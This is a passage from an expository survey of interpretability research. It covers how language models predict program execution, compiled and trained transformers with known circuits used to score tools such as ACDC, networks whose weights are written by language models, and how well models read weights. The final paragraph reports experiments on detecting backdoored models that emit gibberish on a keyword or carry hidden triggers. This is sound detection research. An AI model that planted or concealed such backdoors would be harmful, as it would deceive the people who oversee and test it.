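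Training on traces improves predictions. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) cites a Meta experiment in which adding Python traces to the training data of an 8-billion-weight model raised its accuracy on CRUXEval, a test of predicting the outputs of short functions, from 44.6 to 73.9 per cent. The model's score on repairing real software barely changed, from 18.6 to 18.4 per cent.

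Much of the benefit depends on writing the steps down. Meta's report, *CWM* (2025), finds that predicting the full trace works about as well on CRUXEval as free-form reasoning. When CWM gives the return value in one step, it does worse than with ordinary prompting. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) reports that further training on debugger records raises CWM's one-step accuracy from 58.1 to 77.9 per cent, but accuracy still falls as the model predicts further ahead.

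Chen and colleagues tested recent general models on 400 cases from Python and C++ programs, without letting them run any code. Each case has a short run and a longer run of the same program. The models had to predict the output of both runs. For the longer run, they also had to predict the values of selected variables inside and after a loop. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
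|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without written reasoning, the models almost never gave the right values for variables in the middle of a run. An interpreter that kept its variables in the residual stream would have those values available at that point. However, the questions about variables also used modified code and required a special answer format. Chen and colleagues say that the gaps between the columns don't isolate an internal mechanism for tracking state.

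Correct answers are just as hard to interpret. In one case the program loops over a string of 1,002 characters, "01" repeated 501 times. A model could get the right values by executing every iteration in its reasoning, or by using the repetition to work out a formula. Longer and less regular programs are still difficult. On one routine from a Python library for graphs, the best model got 6 of 120 answers right, and the others got none.

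*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of five code models with 2 to 12 billion weights, but it studied the roles of variables rather than full program execution. The researchers trained probes to recognise a variable's role, such as counting through a loop or holding the largest value so far. The probes worked well, and usually gave a lower score when an edit removed the role.

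The causal test was less successful. Vasson and colleagues added or removed directions associated with a role while three of the models wrote code. This often changed the variables' roles, but it also broke programs. When they counted only changes that left a program passing its tests, these directions had no clear overall advantage over random ones. Even a perfect probe for roles wouldn't show that a model tracks a variable's value, because a role describes how a program uses the variable.

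*From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) follows predictions through the layers of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder models on small, controlled execution tasks. It uses CRUXEval only to compare accuracy, because that benchmark's answers are several tokens long and don't fit the layer-by-layer analysis.

Very little is known about how large models predict what a program will do. The studies of CWM and the newest general models measure the models' answers, and none of those described here identifies a memory cell or a program counter inside a model. The causal evidence comes from studies of models trained on a single small task, or of single arithmetic operations in general models.

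### Component by component

The table pairs each component of the hand-built machines with the closest match researchers have found in trained models. Where the only evidence is a model's accuracy, the model may not contain the component.

| Component of the constructions | Nearest learned counterpart | Evidence | Size of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory by address | Lookup by variable name, with names and numbers in separate directions | Patching of positions, heads and directions (Wu and colleagues) | 37.8 million weights |
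| Overwriting memory | Trace entries that give new values and mark unchanged ones | Accuracy of written traces; mechanism unknown (*Debugging code world models*) | CWM, a large language model |
| Program counter | The current line of code, written into the trace | Accuracy of written traces; no internal counter identified (*Debugging code world models*) | CWM, a large language model |
| One step at a time, in a single pass | Combination of steps in pairs, sometimes after a parity calculation | Patching and probes (Li and colleagues) | Mainly 160 million weights |
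| One step at a time, in a loop | One or more steps per pass in some looped transformers | Patching and probes, with large differences between training runs | Mostly small models trained on one task |
| Exact arithmetic | Many overlapping rules that each favour a range or pattern of answers | Patching and removal of units (Nikankin and colleagues; Naganna and colleagues) | 1 to 70 billion weights |
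| Running a whole program from its text | Prediction of outputs, much better with written reasoning | Accuracy only (Chen and colleagues) | 27 billion weights and larger |

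## Using hand-built transformers to test and direct interpretability searches

Researchers looking for mechanisms in trained networks can use hand-built transformers in two ways. They can run a search tool on a compiled model, whose mechanism they already know, and check whether the tool finds the right parts. They can also treat a program written for transformers as a hypothesis about what a trained model does, and test that hypothesis on the model.

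### Scoring a tool on a compiled model

Most of these tools look for circuits. A circuit is the set of components and connections in a network that produces a particular behaviour. The search treats each attention head and MLP as a node in a graph. Every component adds to the residual stream and all later ones read from it, so an edge runs from each component to every later one. The graph for GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges.

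Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces what the later component receives from the earlier one with the value from a run on a different input. If this changes the network's output by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC deletes the edge. The remaining edges are the proposed circuit.

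In a compiled model, the program determines which edges belong to the circuit, so a researcher can score a circuit-finding tool by counting the edges it gets right and wrong. Suppose a model has 20 edges, the program uses 4 of them, and the tool keeps 5, of which 3 are correct. The tool found 3 of the 4 true edges, a true-positive rate of 0.75, and wrongly kept 2 of the other 16, a false-positive rate of 0.125. Lowering the threshold for keeping an edge would make the tool keep more edges, and both rates would tend to rise. The researcher plots the two rates against each other for many thresholds and measures the area under the curve. An area of 1 means that some threshold perfectly separates the true edges from the rest, while guessing would give an area of 0.5.

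The alternative is to score a tool against circuits worked out by hand in trained models. Conmy and colleagues also did this, but they warn that such circuits probably include edges that don't matter and omit some that do. One such circuit, which completes a sentence with the right name, has 1,041 edges. If a tool returns a different set of edges, nobody can be sure which set is wrong.

ACDC's compiled test cases were two Tracr models, one that reverses a list and one that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are x. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced activations with values from other inputs, although it scored higher than two rival methods on reversal. When it used zeros instead, it recovered both circuits perfectly at every threshold above zero.

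A likely reason is that both programs depend on positions, which are the same in every list of equal length. For example, the first layer of the reversal program computes the length of the list. If ACDC replaces that value with the one from another list of the same length, nothing changes, so ACDC deletes an edge that the program needs. Replacing the value with zero destroys it. Zeros are also harmless in the idle parts of a Tracr model, whose output is already zero. In a trained model, a component may never output zero, so this perfect score is weak evidence that zeros would work well there.

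### Training a network to follow a known program

Two projects from 2024 gave researchers more models with known circuits. TracrBench is a collection of 121 RASP programs that Tracr can compile. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains 86 small transformers trained to follow known programs internally. Of these, 59 follow programs from TracrBench, 26 follow programs written by GPT-4, and one follows a simplified version of the circuit for completing names.

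Gupta and colleagues compile each program with Tracr. They then create an ordinary transformer with up to four heads per layer, which is usually more than the compiled model has. They match each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, and each compiled MLP to the MLP in the same layer. Some of the new heads have no counterpart in the program and should not take part in the computation.

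Training makes the two models respond in the same way to patching. For an input $b$ with correct answer $y_b$, and a second input $s$, it minimises

$$L\big(P_v(b,s),\,N_v(b,s)\big) + w\,L\big(y_b,\,N_u(b,s)\big) + L\big(y_b,\,N(b)\big)$$

Here $L$ measures the difference between two outputs. $P_v(b,s)$ is the compiled model's output on $b$ after component $v$ is patched with its value from the run on $s$, and $N_v(b,s)$ is the new network's output after the same patch to the corresponding component. In the second term, $u$ is a component with no counterpart, so patching it should leave the answer unchanged. The third term rewards correct answers when nothing is patched. The weight $w$ ranges from 0.4 to 10, depending on the task.

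For the program that computes the running fraction of x's, let $b$ be the input x, a, c, x and let $s$ be a, x, c, x. The correct outputs for $b$ are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. If the trainer copies the component that holds `is_x` from the run on $s$ into the run on $b$, the network should output 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, as the compiled model does.

Training continued until the main models passed both kinds of patching test on every validation example. Without the second term, the networks still responded correctly to patches of the assigned components, but other components also affected the answers.

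Gupta and colleagues scored five tools on 16 of these models. ACDC clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which uses training to find the components a network can do without. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74 per cent of the time, and the difference was statistically significant ($p \approx 0.0004$). Earlier tests on a handful of circuits, including the two Tracr models, had not shown which of the two methods was better.

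They also tested edge attribution patching, which saves time by using gradients to estimate the effect of each patch instead of running the patch. The plain version performed badly, but the performance of a version that averages gradients over several points was statistically indistinguishable from that of ACDC.

The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the models. They found that the models had very small gradients, perhaps because they were trained to perfect scores, and small gradients would put tools that rely on them at a disadvantage. The known circuits may not be completely right either, since replacing components outside the circuit with zeros changed the answers. However, Gupta and colleagues note that researchers widely regard this kind of replacement as unreliable.

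### Whether compiled models are too clean

Tracr models may be too easy a test for interpretability tools. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own coordinates. A tool that relies on these properties could do well on Tracr models and then fail on a trained model.

Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on three models for each of 11 tasks, one compiled with Tracr, one from InterpBench and one trained in the ordinary way. They disabled the components that ACDC rejected and recorded how accuracy changed with ACDC's threshold. On every task, the InterpBench model behaved more like the ordinary one than the compiled model did. Circuits also seem harder to find in the InterpBench models than in the Tracr models.

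Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, although their models have no known program. They studied two transformers with the same architecture, which other researchers had trained on simple stories. Training forced about 98 per cent of the weights in one of them to zero.

The researchers set each sampled weight to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python function describing those places. The function passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the function applied undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it only everywhere else undid at most 25 per cent.

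Reliable descriptions existed for 9.6 per cent of the non-zero weights in the sparse model and 1.5 per cent in the ordinary one. The figures were 15 per cent for a sparse model trained on code and 0.4 per cent for Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model. So the objection holds for at least one method, which mostly stops working when the weights are not sparse.

Nobody has shown that the ranking of tools on InterpBench carries over to large language models. Gupta and colleagues point out that each of their networks runs only one small algorithm, whereas predicting text involves many tasks at once. They suggest that a tool that can't find the circuit even in these networks won't give accurate results in a large model, which would make failure on a compiled model more informative than success.

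### Starting the search from a program

ACDC identifies the parts of a network that matter, but a person still has to work out what they compute. Researchers can also start with a candidate program and look for its variables in the network. Sun and Toneva point out that researchers have no systematic way of coming up with candidates. RASP helps because its programs specify which heads and variables to look for.

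The researcher first writes the shortest program she can for the task. This is a sensible first guess if Zhou and colleagues are right that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program, although in Shaw and colleagues' parity experiments the models seemed more likely to learn the program with the fewest layers. She then works out which variables the program would store and where. Next, she writes a rival program that gives the same answers and looks for an intervention for which the two programs predict different outputs.

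Suppose a network must decide whether a list contains each of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 exactly once, and it gives its answer at a separate position after the list. One program checks for duplicates. In its first layer, each position counts how often its number occurs, and the second layer checks that every count is 1. Another program sorts the list. In its first layer, each position counts the numbers smaller than its own, which gives its number's place in the sorted list. Later layers move the numbers to their places and compare the result with 1, 2, 3.

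Both programs answer "yes" for the list 1, 2, 3. After the first layer of that run, the researcher replaces the vector at one position with the vector at the same position in a run on another list that has the same number there. Because the number stays the same, the swap can change only what the network has computed about it.

| Position replaced | List that supplies the new vector | Answer if the network looks for duplicates | Answer if the network sorts |
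|---|---|---|---|
| First (number 1) | 1, 1, 3 | no | yes |
| Second (number 2) | 3, 2, 3 | yes | no |

In the first test, the copied count of 1s is two instead of one, but neither list has a number smaller than 1. In the second test, 2 occurs once in both lists, but the copied vector marks it as the smallest number, so sorting would put it in the same position as the 1. A trained network may do this computation in a later layer, so the researcher repeats both tests after each layer.

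The answer might also stay "yes" in both tests, because the network could be running a third program that is shorter than either of the others. One head at the answer position can average over the whole list to get each number's share of it, and the MLP can check that the shares are equal. This network stores no counts or places at the list positions. A researcher who had thought only of the first two programs might keep looking for them in other layers, or accept whichever fitted slightly better.

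Something like this happened with sorting, where Weiss and colleagues' one-layer networks apparently used symbol frequencies instead of the RASP program's pairwise comparisons.

The predictions matched the results better for rearrangements of objects. Li, Guo and Andreas's patching experiments showed the doubling pattern expected from Liu and colleagues' pairwise construction, but some of the models also computed parity first, which the construction doesn't include.

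A trained model can follow the predicted program and still contain other mechanisms. Wu, Geiger and Millière's model, for example, looked up variables by name but also kept a crude rule for answers on the first line. Sun and Toneva stress that a match between a program and a network is necessary but doesn't prove that the network runs the program. The networks that Gupta and colleagues trained without the second term are an example, since they matched the program in every test of the assigned components. A thorough search therefore also patches the components that the program doesn't use.

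As a further check, the researcher can run the whole search on a hand-built network compiled from the rival program. If she still seems to find her first program there, a positive result on the trained model is only weak evidence that it runs that program. To avoid relying on a single unrealistic network per program, she can train variants with Gupta and colleagues' method, as Sun and Toneva did for their six programs.

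### Networks written by language models

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a language model can write a network's weights without a compiler. Their main example is a network with 20,486 weights that plays a small version of Breakout, the game in which a paddle bounces a ball to knock out bricks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote all the weights in a single reply, without running any code.

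In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) report that this network scored 517, while a network of the same design that the MIT group had trained by reinforcement learning scored 25. They think the training was probably poorly tuned, since another group's trained network scored 679, possibly under different conditions. When they repeated the experiment three times, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307.

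To test whether Astra had memorized such a network instead of designing one, Goworek and colleagues asked it to write networks for two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. The network for the standard game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these versions, while the networks written for them averaged 515 on both, so Astra had evidently worked from the new rules.

The written network is a program expressed as weights. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. It ignores the bricks. Two of the six units track the direction of the ball, and the other four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column.

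Goworek and colleagues gave Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the network's weights and the rules of the game, and asked each to turn the network back into Python without running it. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra's networks classified only 50 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, a task for which there is no short program. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82 per cent, and a trained network of the same design reaches 97 per cent.

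Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to transformers in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*. Their agent writes the weights in code, sees the model's accuracy on sample problems and revises it 30 to 50 times, but is not allowed to train it. With Opus 5.5, all 26 runs on 13 tasks, including sorting, multiplication and edit distance, reached 100 per cent accuracy on 2,000 new examples. The smallest models with perfect scores on the sample problems had a median of 166 parameters.

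To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, one of these models repeats a block of three ReLU units 1,000 times. Each round makes the replacement

$$(A, B) \;\leftarrow\; (|A - B|,\ \min(A, B))$$

For 12 and 8, the pairs are (4, 8), (4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, 0). After that nothing changes, and the answer is 4. The pair 999 and 1 takes all 1,000 rounds.

Mehta and colleagues also had Opus 5.5 describe each model in at most 200 words, then asked a fresh session to rebuild it from the description. Every rebuilt model for the 13 tasks was perfectly accurate, but accuracy alone is weak evidence about the descriptions, because Opus can write such models without one. Model size is better evidence, since the rebuilt models had on average 1.7 times as many parameters as the originals, while models written without a description had about 2,000 times as many.

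The method works less well on language. Its transformers scored well above the baseline on three of four standard tests, such as judging whether a film review is positive, but the best model for the film-review test relies on 1,515 handwritten word patterns.

Networks whose weights are written by a language model would add variety to the test cases for interpretability tools. They come with an explanation of what their parts do, and their tasks are not limited to those that someone has programmed in RASP. But unlike a compiler, a language model doesn't guarantee that the weights match the explanation, so someone has to check each network. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) releases ten such networks for playing games, along with independent programs that verify their play.

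They are also as artificially tidy as Tracr models. In Astra's Breakout network, 4 per cent of the weights are nonzero, with a median magnitude of 10, while in a network trained on the game nearly all are nonzero, with a median magnitude of 0.08. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examined 21 of Mehta and colleagues' 24 published language-task models and found that 99 per cent of the parameters were exactly zero.

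Ordinary training doesn't make hand-built networks more realistic. In the same study, a single standard training update destroyed most of a hand-built game network's ability. Gupta and colleagues' approach may be more promising, because it trains a new network to follow the hand-built one.

### How well language models read weights

Astra and Opus 5.5 read the written Breakout network perfectly, but trained networks are harder. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) compared language models on 42 tasks that involve reading or changing weights. The models could analyse the weights numerically, but the rules limited or forbade running the networks. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, which also account for any damage to other abilities.

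| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying what a network does or where a mechanism is | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Writing a network from scratch | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Repairing a network | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Recognising that a requested change is impossible | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

GPT-6.1-sol attempted only 9 of the 13 repair tasks. All the scores are lower bounds because Marasini and colleagues gave zero to every run their software flagged for a possible rule violation, and they had not yet reviewed the flagged runs. Opus scored about as well as guessing would at recognising impossible changes.

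Repairs work best when a fault has a single cause. The MIT group had Astra edit 131,072 weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which raised its score on a maths test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. According to the Russian news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), Qwen had mostly failed because it repeated itself until it ran out of space, and Astra found a direction in two layers linked to this repetition. Astra didn't significantly improve Gemma 3 270M, whose mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause. Astra could also run Qwen here, so the repair did not come from reading weights alone.

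Even correct readings can be shallow. Goworek and colleagues showed Astra and Opus 5.5 the MIT group's four trained game-playing networks, and both named the right game every time without tools. But each first-layer weight in these networks belongs to a particular square of the board and a particular kind of object, so a person can see much the same thing in a simple heat map. Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three games of their own. Astra described the layout of the board correctly but mostly missed the rules. In a game where moles pop up from holes, it didn't recognise the action that hits them. In all three runs, it mistook another game, in which a falling asteroid dodges a spaceship's bullets, for the arcade game Frogger.

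In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) found that Opus 5.5 fills such gaps with familiar examples. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, some of them on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photos of animals and vehicles. Opus correctly identified the dataset and noticed that the output layer divides the ten classes into two groups. Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to different outputs. Opus still found the two groups, but it named the classes in their usual order, and every pair it interpreted was wrong. It also mistook a highly accurate classifier of satellite images for one trained on animal photos.

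Reading weights would be most useful for finding hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Goworek and colleagues trained pairs of language models with 190 million weights each, where one model in each pair produces gibberish whenever its input contains a certain keyword. Astra, which read the weights as text, identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples were spread throughout training. When they came at the end, it succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, which could be luck. In a harder test, Astra did no better than chance at distinguishing a harmless set of added weights for Qwen from one with a hidden trigger, and it did not identify the trigger or the behaviour it set off in any of the 64 runs.
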